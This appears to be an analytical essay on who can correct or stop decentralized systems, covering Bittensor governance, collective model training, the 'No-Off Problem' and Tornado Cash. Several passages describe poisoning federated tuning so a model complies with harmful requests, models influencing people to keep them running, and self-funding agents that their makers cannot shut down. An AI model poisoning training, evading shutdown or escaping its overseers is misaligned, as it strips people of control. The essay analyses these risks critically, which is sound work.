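The Opentensor Foundation's three keyholders, whom Bittensor calls the Triumvirate, used their master permission to put every new version of Bittensor's reward rule on the chain. As of mid-2026 nobody else had a vote, because the developers had removed the senate, which consisted of the validators with the most stake on the root network.

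Arbos explained in July 2026 that the developers now test each change on a copy of the live network, and that their release system verifies that the keyholders sign exactly the code it produced. These automated checks reduce the risk of a faulty or tampered release, but they don't give anyone else a say in what the release contains.

The foundation plans to give up its role. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, also known as Const, stepped down as its chief executive in February 2026, according to The TAO Daily. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that in May he presented a roadmap for dissolving the foundation and introducing on-chain governance that summer. But Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) still described the on-chain system as not yet deployed on 3 August, and none of the releases Bittensor lists up to October introduced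 it. Gaspar gives the end of 2026 as the target for fully decentralized governance.

### A vote that passes changes by default

Under the plan, only approved proposers, of whom there could be at most 20, could submit a change. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve it within seven days, or it would fail. If they did, up to 32 voters would review it. Sixteen seats would go to the root validators with the most stake, averaged over time, and 16 to the subnet owners whose best subnets have the highest average token prices. Someone who qualified for both groups would have one vote.

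The review would start with a 24-hour delay, which votes against the change would gradually lengthen to up to two days. If at least 75 per cent voted in favour, the change would take effect in the next block. If at least 51 per cent voted against, the chain would cancel it. Otherwise the change would take effect when the delay ended.

People who don't vote would help a change pass under this system. In most voting systems, a change needs support to pass, so not voting makes it harder to pass or has no effect. The table assumes that 32 different people fill the seats and that the percentages refer to all 32, so cancelling a change takes 17 votes.

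| For | Against | Not voting | Planned rule | If 17 reviewers had to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | Takes effect | Fails |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | Takes effect | Fails |
| 3 | 17 | 12 | Cancelled | Fails |
| 17 | 15 | 0 | Takes effect | Takes effect |

This design makes sense because in many DAOs so few people vote that requiring approval can block every change, including urgent repairs. But objectors would have little time, because 17 people would have to read a change, recognise a problem and vote within a day or two. An earlier draft would have given them one hour at first, according to The TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, and the foundation would have controlled most of the proposers.

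The reviewers could cancel a change but not propose one. If the Triumvirate were content with a bad reward rule, the reviewers could not replace it, even if all 32 agreed. They could not replace the Triumvirate either, because changing its membership would require the same procedure, and two Triumvirate members could block the change.

The choice of reviewers could also let the subnet owners who earn most under the current reward rule block changes to it. Token prices largely determine subnets' rewards, and the owners of the subnets with the highest prices would get 16 of the 32 seats, one vote short of what they need to cancel a change. If just one person qualified for both groups, there would be 31 voters, and 16 votes would be enough.

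Even after deployment, the review would add no check on the Triumvirate until these seats were filled, according to Learn Bittensor.

### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI, the company behind the Covenant-72B model, ran three subnets on Bittensor: Templar for training models, Grail for refining them, and Basilica for computing power. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that Covenant was leaving. Dare wrote that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and deployed changes "without process and without consensus" (quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emission to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company during disputes.

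Steeves replied the next day and, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), denied being able to suspend emissions. Steeves had sold some of Covenant's subnet tokens because, in Steeves's account, the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all their miners' rewards. The sales were worth less than 1 per cent of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in a Discord channel, but described the posts as honest criticism and said that Dare had remained a moderator. Steeves did not know what the accusation about the infrastructure meant.

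The two accounts of the emission may describe the same events. Bittensor was still using the flow rule in April, so selling a subnet's tokens lowered its score. A large holder could therefore reduce the subnet's income without any special key. The blockchain records such sales, but not whether Steeves meant them as punishment. Even if the denial is true and Steeves had no personal power to stop emission, the Triumvirate could have installed code that did so.

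Gaspar wrote that Steeves had dispelled many of the allegations. But, as The Block pointed out, Steeves did not answer the most serious one, that a single person effectively controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documents confirm that the holders of three keys can change the rules without a vote, but they don't show whether one person directs those holders.

Later events give Dare's account some support. In May Steeves announced four grounds for using the new switch that stops a subnet's emission, including burning all miners' rewards with no plan to resume paying them. The TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* gives the starting date as 26 May, less than seven weeks after Steeves denied being able to suspend emission. The announcement shows that Steeves still spoke for the network on the use of its central powers after stepping down from the foundation,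 though it doesn't prove that the April denial was false. Travis Millott, a committed supporter of Bittensor, accepted the grounds in principle but objected that nobody could control the people applying them, and suggested that the power should expire at a fixed block.

Dare's conduct also drew criticism. The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) traced two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO and together worth about $10 million, to Dare's sale of subnet tokens within hours of the announcement. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours and later to about $262, a drop of 22 per cent in total. Covenant's subnet tokens lost as much as 40 per cent almost at once, according to Gaspar, so investors in Dare's project were among those who lost most.

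Many in the community called it a "rug pull", in which insiders sell their tokens and abandon the project. The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and given Dare the key to Templar for free. The sale is good evidence that Dare put Covenant's money ahead of its token holders, but it isn't evidence about who controls the Triumvirate.

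Covenant's three subnets stayed on the chain after the team that built them left. The team's work was open source, so others could continue it, and by May a group was training a model with 1 billion parameters on Templar's old subnet, compared with 72 billion for Covenant's model. Ownership was a harder problem. Learn Bittensor explains that, at the time, an owner could stop managing a subnet and still collect 18 per cent of its emission, and the subnet's investors could do nothing about it.

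### Taking a subnet from its owner

Steeves responded within hours of Dare's announcement by proposing that people who locked up a subnet's tokens be able to transfer its ownership to another team. He had planned to let token holders elect subnet owners when subnet tokens launched in 2025, but postponed this to give new owners more control.

The resulting rule, called conviction, took effect in July 2026. A token holder locks tokens in support of a hotkey, the key that a participant uses for everyday operations, and the hotkey gains conviction over time. If a lock of *m* tokens stays in place, its conviction after *t* days is about

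*m* × (1 − e^(−*t*/43)).

A challenger's conviction reaches 63 per cent of the locked amount after 43 days and 86 per cent after 86 days, while locks in support of the current owner count in full immediately. By default, locks also release their tokens gradually, so a challenger has to choose a permanent lock to keep building conviction. The developers had already made challenges faster by shortening the half-life of conviction growth from 90 days in May, according to The TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*, to about 30 days in the July formula.

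Under the July rule, ownership of a subnet more than a year old passed to the hotkey with the most conviction once the subnet's total conviction exceeded 10 per cent of its outstanding tokens. The total included the owner's locks, so an owner who locked tokens as a defence could help a challenger reach the threshold.

Two releases in August changed the threshold. Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade* (2026) explains that version 446 stopped counting tokens that the network owned or had burned, since nobody could use them to support a challenger. This made the accounting more accurate but also made takeovers cheaper. Version 447 required the winning hotkey alone to have more than 18 per cent of the remaining tokens.

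Suppose a subnet has 1.25 million tokens outstanding by the July count, and the network owns or has burned 250,000 of them. The owner has 45,000 in conviction, a challenger has 46,000 and other people have 9,000, for a total of 100,000. In July the total had to reach 125,000, so the owner was safe. Version 446 lowered that threshold to 100,000, and the challenger would have won with 4.6 per cent of the eligible tokens. Under version 447 the challenger needs more than 180,000.

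Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates what it would have cost to take over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough.

| Rule | Median cost | Subnets costing under 1,000 TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Before version 446 | 2,182 TAO | 13 |
| Version 446 | 1,765 TAO | 23 |
| Version 447 | 3,915 TAO | 5 |

Registering a new subnet cost about 1,300 TAO in July, so under version 446 at least 23 established subnets cost less to seize than a new one cost to register. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026) dates the correction to 14 August. Version 446 had also gone live that month, so the mistake lasted less than two weeks. The owner's hotkey still had the most conviction on every eligible subnet, so nobody had exploited the mistake. Conviction grows too slowly for a new challenger to have built up much in that time. Like the waiting period in The DAO, this slow growth gave the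 developers time to repair the rule.

Conviction gives dissenters a way to change a subnet's objective without the Triumvirate's help, since a new owner can rewrite the scoring model. In the example, a challenger who permanently locked 250,000 tokens would pass 180,000 after about 55 days. But the owner could see this coming and keep the subnet by locking more than the challenger, which would take effect immediately. The rule is most useful against owners who have left or can't afford to respond, because an owner with enough tokens can keep a bad scoring model in place.

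A wealthy challenger could also take over a subnet that works well. Steeves argued in April that validators could refuse to cooperate, which would leave the attacker with a key but no working market (The TAO Daily, *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade*). He also said an attacker would need the support of all the subnet's token holders, but 18 per cent is enough if the owner's side has less.

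The TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday’s Novelty Search* reports that a community member called Striker thought the rule would drive founders away. After raising outside money, many founders keep only 9 to 12 per cent of their subnet's emission, and they would now have to lock tokens to keep control of it. Striker also expected owners to get around the rule by betting against their own tokens while keeping them locked. Gaspar noted that owners might also sell locked tokens through private deals. If these workarounds succeeded, Conviction would replace some absent owners without preventing another sale like Covenant's.

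### Ocean Protocol's withdrawal

Ocean Protocol left another decentralized AI project, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, six months before Covenant left Bittensor. Ocean, which builds tools for sharing and selling data, had formed the alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET in 2024. The three agreed to merge their tokens into one, initially using Fetch.ai's token, FET. On 9 October 2025 Ocean's foundation withdrew its directors from the alliance and resigned its membership.

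By then, holders had exchanged about 81 per cent of all OCEAN tokens for FET, and Ocean's departure did not reverse those exchanges. Around 37,000 wallets still held the other 270 million OCEAN. Ocean planned to support these tokens by using income from its products to buy some back and destroy them. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean's side of converting 661 million OCEAN meant for the community into about 286 million FET and selling much of it. Ocean denied wrongdoing.

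Ocean was in a stronger position than Covenant because it had helped found the alliance, had directors on its board, and could return to a token of its own. Covenant had no formal role in Bittensor's governance, and its subnet tokens existed only on Bittensor. Both could take their staff and software, but neither could refund what token holders had paid to join the shared project. Leaving also gave them no power over the rules they left behind. Covenant's departure led to the conviction rule only because Bittensor's developers chose to respond to it.

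### Speed and control

Dissenters who stay in Bittensor can try to persuade the developers, and sometimes they succeed. When the developers proposed to end income from staking on the root network, strong objections led them to look for an alternative. But if the developers had ignored the objections, nobody could have voted the proposal down. Node operators can refuse an upgrade, but only approved authorities can add blocks, so the objectors would probably have to start their own chain, as objectors on Steem did when they created Hive.

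Bittensor's rapid revisions are therefore better evidence of central control than of decentralized correction. The developers repaired the takeover rule in days because they needed only the keyholders' approval. The same arrangement let them favour new subnets in June and stop favouring them in July. In both cases, other participants could comment, sell their tokens or leave, but they could not decide whether the changes were adopted.

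Between May and October, the developers delivered conviction, three versions of the reward rule and a switch for stopping emission, while the voting system that would restrict the keyholders missed its summer target date. The delay may be justified, because a flaw in voting code can let an attacker take control of a network, as happened at Tornado Cash. But the keyholders also decide when the system is ready, and nobody else can force them to give up their power.

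## Can a model trained by many parties be given a new objective?

Bittensor's keyholders can issue a single release that changes what the network pays for. Changing a trained model's objective usually requires further training. One team with a copy of the model can often do this in weeks. It is harder when many parties share the training, because they have to switch to the new objective together or let someone make the change for them.

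### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A coordinator sends the current model to all the parties. Each party trains it for a while on its own data to reduce its own loss, then sends back the result. The coordinator averages the results in proportion to each party's data and starts the next round. If party 1 has *n*₁ of the *n* records and its training changes a weight to *w*₁, the new shared value is

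*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + …

Suppose one hospital has 900 records and another has 100. Training moves one weight to 2.0 at the large hospital and 5.0 at the small one, so the weight in the shared model is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.3.

Either the hospitals or the coordinator can introduce a new objective. The hospitals can change the loss they minimize, for example by adding a penalty for illnesses missed in older patients. This requires every hospital to cooperate, and the coordinator can't easily check that they have, because the records stay on site. The coordinator can change the weighting without the hospitals' help. Weighting both hospitals equally would favour the small hospital's patients and give an average of 3.5 instead of 2.3. It can also replace the average with a different aggregation rule.

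A language model's objective can also be changed through its reward model, which predicts what people prefer and scores the language model's answers during training. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) had groups of users train a shared preference predictor by federated averaging, without pooling their data. It converged 46 per cent faster and scored 4 per cent better on alignment than centralized training, with nearly the same fairness between groups. Groups can therefore build a reward model together, but if one group's preferences changed, the shared model would change only as far as that group's weight in the average allowed.

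Most federated systems have a coordinator, who can change every part of the objective except the parties' own losses. Singh and colleagues note that newer peer-to-peer versions remove this role. Nobody can then change the weighting of these losses for everyone, so each participant has to install a new rule separately, as Bitcoin's node operators do. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, adds that these versions typically assume participants are trustworthy.

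### When only some parties adopt the correction

In a hypothetical network, ten parties with equal amounts of data each send an update for one weight. Six still train on the old objective and send +1. Four have adopted the new one and send −1. The mean is (6 − 4) / 10 = +0.2, so the weight keeps moving in the old direction at a fifth of the speed. If the four adopters held 60 per cent of the data, the mean weighted by data would be −0.2 and the weight would move in the new direction, even though most parties still trained on the old objective.

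Training that is open to strangers can't safely rely on a plain mean of the parties' updates. If nine parties send +1 and a saboteur sends −1,000, the mean is −99.1. Long cites a proof that no weighted average can withstand this kind of attack, because a hostile update can be as large as the attacker likes. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of unusual updates. For example, a trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and a median takes the middle value.

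| Parties on the new objective | Mean | Mean after trimming two from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | +0.6 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 of 10 | +0.2 | +0.33 | +1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | −0.2 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

With four adopters, the median is the same as if nobody had adopted the correction, and with six it is the same as if everybody had. The rule that keeps out a hostile minority therefore also discards a correction that only a minority has adopted, because the two can't be told apart from the numbers alone. Real updates vary more than these and cover billions of weights, so a minority would usually have some effect. But the first parties to adopt a correction may see little result, which gives the others less reason to follow.

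The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a round in which everyone switches. If a coordinator is in charge, it could instead accept updates only from parties that have already switched.

Robust rules also protect less than their name suggests. Long describes one method for peer-to-peer training that is proven to work only if at most 9.09 per cent of participants are hostile, and notes that such methods don't extend to models split across several machines. Researchers have also found attacks that make a model practically useless despite a proven defence. A network's rules could therefore block an honest correction from 40 per cent of its members and still fail to stop a skilled attacker.

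In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested a shared language model trained by parties with directly conflicting objectives. Some trained it to follow ordinary instructions, while others secretly trained it to comply with harmful requests. The attack reduced the model's safety rate by as much as 70 per cent. Existing defences raised it by at most 4 percentage points. When the coordinator instead generated examples of safe behaviour and trained the combined model on them afterwards, the rate rose by up to 69 points.

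This result is encouraging for someone trying to correct an objective, because a coordinator who trains the model last doesn't need to persuade the other parties or identify the hostile ones. But a coordinator with a bad objective could use the same final step to override everyone else.

### Training open to strangers

Three recent projects let outsiders contribute computing power to a large language model over the Internet. The outsiders' role differed greatly between projects, but the organisers chose the objective in all three.

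| | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Outside participants | A changing pool of contributors | At least 70, about 17 per round | 330 machines |
| What they supplied | Sample answers | Updates to the whole model | Computation for the middle layers |
| Main check | Did the right model produce the answer? | Does the update reduce the model's error? | Is the machine running approved software? |
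| Who set the objective | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Who could stop the official run | Prime Intellect, which ran the training cluster | Whoever ran the validator that selected updates | Pluralis, which ran the first and last layers |

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of reinforcement learning that started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. Contributors' machines attempted mathematics and programming problems, and Prime Intellect's own cluster used the attempts to update the weights. Contributors did roughly 82 per cent of the computation but had no control over what the model learned from it.

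Prime Intellect did not trust the contributors to run the right model, so it required each machine to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A validator could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the machine had produced the answers. A formula also assigned the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones. The network penalized and expelled machines whose work failed the checks.

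Covenant-72B gave outsiders a larger role. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Participants trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then uploaded a compressed update. A validator tested some of the updates on small batches of text to see whether each improved the model's predictions. On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and the validator included updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate.

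This check selects updates that serve the existing objective. Suppose a participant decided that the training text taught the model to write scams, and trained on cleaner text instead. The update might improve the model, but the validator would reward it only if it also improved predictions of the original text. The validator also gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to them. This rule was meant to catch people who copied others' work, but it could also penalize someone who chose different data for a good reason. Correcting the model would have required changing the validator's test first.

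The organisers adjusted the training during the run. When fewer participants joined than planned, they held one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, constant for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress slowed, they cut the rate for applying the combined updates from 1 to 0.65. A participant who kept the old setting would have ended the next round with different weights from everyone else, and the validator checked whether participants' models were synchronised. As with a hard fork, participants had to adopt the change or lose their place in the run. But since each had a full copy of the model, a group that disagreed could have continued training separately.

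Contributors to Pluralis-8B had no such option. Pluralis split the model into seven consecutive stages (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). A contributor's machine held one of the five middle stages, received numbers from the previous stage and returned numbers for the next. Pluralis ran the last stage, which calculates the loss, on its own machines. It also ran all the machines that averaged the weights within each stage.

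A central service admitted only contributors running unmodified software and gave them credentials that soon expired, so Pluralis could expel someone by not renewing their credential. The run coped well with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. In tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85 per cent, and it recovered after the failing machines were removed. Those machines had technical faults, but contributors who deliberately withheld their weights could have a similar effect until Pluralis expelled them.

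Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized, because it needed Pluralis's own machines. They say they eventually want a protocol without central orchestration. For now, anyone with suitable hardware can help train the model, but doing so doesn't give them a say in what the model is for.

An operator can also redirect a network without changing any existing model. Nous Research used its Psyche network to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, with approved participants. It announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would next train several new models, because the first run had mainly shown that the method worked and the next ones were meant to be useful.

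### How much retraining does a new objective take?

After the joint training run for Covenant-72B, the team alone fine-tuned the model to make it a chat assistant. This used 14.8 billion tokens (fragments of text), about 1.3 per cent of the 1.1 trillion in the joint run. The resulting model scored 64.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 45.5 and 40.7 per cent for two older chat models of similar size from conventional data centres. A single team can therefore change how a jointly trained model behaves with far less training than the original run, and without asking the people who took part in it.

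INTELLECT-2 shows that a new objective can also fail to take hold. Prime Intellect wanted users to be able to tell the model how long to think, so it added a penalty for missing a target length to the reward for solving the problem:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × the difference in tokens between the answer and its target length.

A correct answer that is 2,000 tokens too long earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. One that is 4,000 tokens too long earns −0.2, less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. The goals of correctness and length therefore conflict whenever a problem needs more thought than the target allows. In both main experiments, the model became much better at solving problems, but the length penalty fell slowly. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the runs were too short for the model to learn to follow a thinking budget precisely. Although Prime Intellect had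 full control of the reward and the weights, the new behaviour still fell short of the specification.

A model's objective may also become harder to change each time it is changed. QwQ-32B was less stable in training than another model built on the same base model. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect this was because QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning, and suggest that each further round of reward training may make a model harder to adjust. This is a hypothesis, since they compared only two models, which also differed in other ways. If it is right, a network that revised a model's reward as often as Bittensor revised its payment rule might eventually have to return to an earlier version of the model.

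Federated unlearning removes one party's influence from a model, for example because that party's data turned out to be false. The obvious method is to train again from the start without that party, which takes a lot of computation. *FedEraser* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposes a faster method. The coordinator keeps a history of the parties' updates, drops those of the unwanted party, and has the other parties do a little new training to adjust the remaining updates. In experiments on four datasets, this was about four times as fast as training again from the start.

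The unlearning method needs a coordinator who saved the updates and former participants who are willing to help. Open training runs may have neither, since many participants leave before the end. Unlearning also only removes a party's influence, so if the remaining parties all trained on the wrong objective, the model will still have that objective.

### Why old copies keep working

Retraining doesn't change the copies that people already have. A node operator who misses a hard fork must upgrade to rejoin the main network, but someone with a complete copy of a model can run it alone, without a newer version or anyone else's approval, for as long as they have suitable hardware.

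The Covenant team released intermediate and final versions of its model under an Apache licence, which lets others modify and redistribute them. If the team published a corrected model on the same terms, others could remove the correction by fine-tuning. Hu and Rong report that modified versions of open models usually appear within days of release. They also cite a review of 16 open problems in managing such models, which concluded that none of the standard safeguards for closed models, such as input filters and central monitoring, can be relied on once the weights are public.

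A network has more control over the copies it pays for. During INTELLECT-2's training, the servers that distributed the weights kept only the last five versions, and the network usually rejected answers from outdated ones. The fingerprint check could detect whether a contributor had used the wrong model. A network that sells a model's answers could use a similar check to pay only for work by the corrected version. This would give miners a reason to switch, but would not affect anyone running the old model for themselves or for customers elsewhere.

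Pluralis wants to prevent copies of its models from existing outside the network. No contributor to Pluralis-8B had the complete model, although Pluralis could probably have assembled it, since it had machines in every stage and saved checkpoints. Long, who works at Pluralis, proposes that future models should be "unextractable", meaning nobody could assemble a usable copy outside the network for less than the cost of training a new model. A correction inside the network would then reach all of the model's users, but they would depend on the network's members to make it.

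### The No-Off Problem

Long's "No-Off Problem" is that no single party can halt a collectively trained model. A company can switch off its own servers, but a model spread over many people's machines keeps working as long as enough of those machines stay online to hold all its parts. If the model earns money, the machines' owners have a reason to keep running it, and others have a reason to join. Long also considers the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might influence people to supply more machines, even without being self-aware.

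**Illustration, with invented numbers.** A model has seven stages, and 40 machines hold a copy of each, making 280 in total. People become worried and 90 per cent of the owners, spread at random, disconnect. The chance that at least one machine remains for a given stage is

1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 98.5 per cent,

and the chance that all seven stages survive is 0.985^7, or about 90 per cent. The model would be much slower but would probably still work. If 99 per cent of the owners left, the chance would fall to about 0.04 per cent. Stopping the model by persuasion therefore takes near-unanimity. Switching off all 40 machines for a single stage would also stop it, at least until somebody restored that stage from a saved copy, but only if someone controlled those machines. Pluralis did control the first and last stages of its own run.

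Long discusses one way outsiders could stop a dangerous model during training, which is to join repeatedly and send bad updates until the training fails. This could work if the network checked only a sample of updates and relied on penalties to deter bad ones. Suppose it checks one update in 20 and confiscates a $1,000 deposit for each bad one it finds. Sending 10,000 bad updates would cost about $500,000 on average, and some 9,500 would pass unchecked. An ordinary participant would gain nothing from this, but a government might be willing to spend that much.

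The remedy has serious weaknesses. A robust aggregation rule might discard the bad updates unless there were many saboteurs. The same attack could also ruin an honest attempt to correct the model. It wouldn't work on a finished model that only answers questions, because such a model doesn't accept updates. Long concedes that the method would also fail if networks learned to verify all work efficiently, which their designers are trying to do. The only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting the communication links between the machines.

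Long nevertheless argues that collective training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. The data and methods would be public, so outsiders could examine them. Many owners would have to agree before anyone could remove a model's safeguards. And if pooling resources produced better models than working alone, companies and countries would have less reason to race one another.

Each of these arguments depends on something that Long does not establish. Public training data can help people find problems, but it doesn't reveal everything a model has learned, so Long goes too far in claiming that openness would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Separate networks could race one another just as companies do. Shared ownership protects people only if the owners vote well, and in Long's design ownership would be proportional to the computing power each person contributed. The largest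 contributors could then have the most votes and the most income to lose from a shutdown. Long also has a professional interest in the conclusion, but still calls the No-Off Problem the core risk of the approach.

The danger also depends on how powerful these models become. Long thought payments would attract far more computing power than any company could assemble, and pointed out that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. So far this has not happened for AI training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* says Internet-based training is far behind centralized training, and that runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Consilience used about 1,000 times less computation. Covenant-72B was larger, but it took less than twice as much computation as Consilience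 by the usual estimate, which multiplies parameters by tokens.

A fair comparison should also include openly released models, which have no off switch either. The owners in Long's design could stop or correct the only working copy if enough of them agreed, but the people who trained an openly released model could not stop or correct every copy even if they all agreed.

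## What if nobody is able to alter the running system?

An openly released model is hard to correct because so many people have copies, but a program on a blockchain can be impossible to correct even if there is only one copy and everyone knows where it is. Tornado Cash, the payment-hiding service whose voting system an attacker captured in 2023, relies on such programs. Neither its developers nor its token holders have been able to change its core contracts since 2020.

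In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running. Hu and Rong use the case to distinguish two failures. In an accountability gap, nobody can find a person or organisation responsible for a system. In an incapacitation gap, the responsible person may be well known but can't change or stop it. Tornado Cash had an incapacitation gap, because its developers were known but couldn't stop it. An agent that an unknown person runs on an ordinary rented server has an accountability gap, although the server's owner could still switch the agent off.

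Hu and Rong argue that ordinary regulation, which works by giving someone instructions, fails if either gap exists. Regulators must identify that person, have legal authority over them and be able to check whether they comply. The person must also be able to change what the system does.

### Six layers of control

Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers. Control of each can lie with one party, with many, or with nobody.

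| Layer | One party in control | Decentralized extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A company keeps the weights and answers requests | Anyone can download and alter the weights |
| Training | One company's data centre | Machines belonging to strangers |
| Compute | A known cloud provider | An open market of machines, some sealed against their own administrators |
| Harness | The provider sets the instructions and tools | Anyone can copy and change them, or the agent varies its own |
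| Identity | A named customer | No traceable person |
| Ownership | An owner who can override the system | Nobody who can override it |

In their view, a system can escape control without being fully decentralized in every layer. For example, if a regulator stops one company from hosting an altered model, someone else with the weights can still run it.

This argument is stronger for a population of agents than for a single one. If an anonymous agent runs on one company's servers, that company can stop it, however open the other five layers are. Correcting the agent is harder because it requires access to the model or the harness. Someone who can only shut the system down must either do so or leave it running with a bad objective.

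### The same code with fewer users

US sanctions greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash, although Hu and Rong are right that the threat and fact of imprisonment had no effect on the operation of its code. In August 2022 the US Treasury prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted its transactions on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, Ethereum alone averaged more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

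The departures also made the service less useful. Tornado Cash hides each payment among others of the same size, so the remaining users become easier to trace as others leave. Cristodaro and colleagues compare the result to a bank run. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The paper's summary mentions a limited recovery, but the weekly figures up to June show no clear rebound.

The effect on the amount of money is less certain. *Regulating decentralized systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) also found a lasting fall in transactions, but reports that net flows into most of the service's pools recovered to their earlier levels or higher. Cristodaro and colleagues instead found persistent outflows.

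Tornado Cash also depends on the validators who add Ethereum's blocks, because they can leave its transactions out. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post by New York Federal Reserve staff, examined the ten largest validators up to the end of 2023. Some added no blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions in a month, while others added more than 700. The two largest, which added about 40 per cent of all blocks, kept accepting these transactions even though the blocks containing them earned 15 to 23 per cent less in fees. If every validator had refused, the contracts would still have been on the chain, but nobody could have used them. If only some refuse, transactions are delayed until a willing validator adds them.

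### Two courts on unalterable code

Pertsev told the Dutch court that the technology made it impossible to prevent abuse. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the judges answered that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. They traced at least $1.2 billion in laundered ether to 36 thefts. The founders had handed governance to token holders in 2020, but Peters & Peters (2024) explains that this didn't help the defence, because the founders kept 30 per cent of the votes and the token holders couldn't change how the contracts worked.

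An American appeals court treated the lack of control differently in November 2024, when it ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the relevant law lets the government block property. The judges held that unalterable contracts are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. Their reasoning does not clearly cover contracts that someone can still change.

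The two rulings give developers mixed incentives. A developer who gives up control may be liable for that choice in the Netherlands, while one who keeps it may leave the software open to American sanctions. The rulings don't contradict each other, since one concerned a person's guilt and the other the wording of a sanctions law.

Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 and is appealing. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not set a hearing date, and DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reported hopes for a hearing in 2027. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone should be responsible forever for what other people do with code that nobody can change. Coin Center's *Expert opinion to the Court of Appeal in the Netherlands*, which the defence requested, points out that carmakers aren't liable for drivers who use cars as weapons. The comparison is somewhat persuasive,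 but the trial court found that Pertsev knew about the laundering and kept improving the service.

US prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023, according to Willkie (2025). Two years later, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

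Prosecution can't repair a contract that is already running, but it may affect what people build next. Some developers may keep a way to correct their systems. Others may stay anonymous, which would create an accountability gap in addition to the incapacitation gap.

### Agents that pay for themselves

Hu and Rong's main AI example is Spore.fun. They report that its self-funding agents have produced five generations of offspring. Because the agents run in sealed hardware and hold the keys to their own wallets, the people who launched them can't inspect them, take their money or shut them down.

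The evidence for this is fairly narrow. Hu and Rong rely on their own earlier field study, and their 2026 paper doesn't report how much the agents earned or whether anyone seriously tried to stop one. Random changes to the offspring's settings are also very different from agents designing better versions of themselves. It is still conjecture that such agents could withstand a determined effort to stop them, or that large populations of them would develop dangerous behaviour that nobody could observe. Hu and Rong also cite work on the technical barriers that still prevent agents from fully supporting themselves.

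Such an agent depends on other people even if its makers have no control over it. The administrator of a sealed machine can unplug it, and the seal depends on the chip's manufacturer. The agent's wallet is on a blockchain, and Sui's validators showed in 2025 that they could move money without its holder's signature if enough of them agreed.

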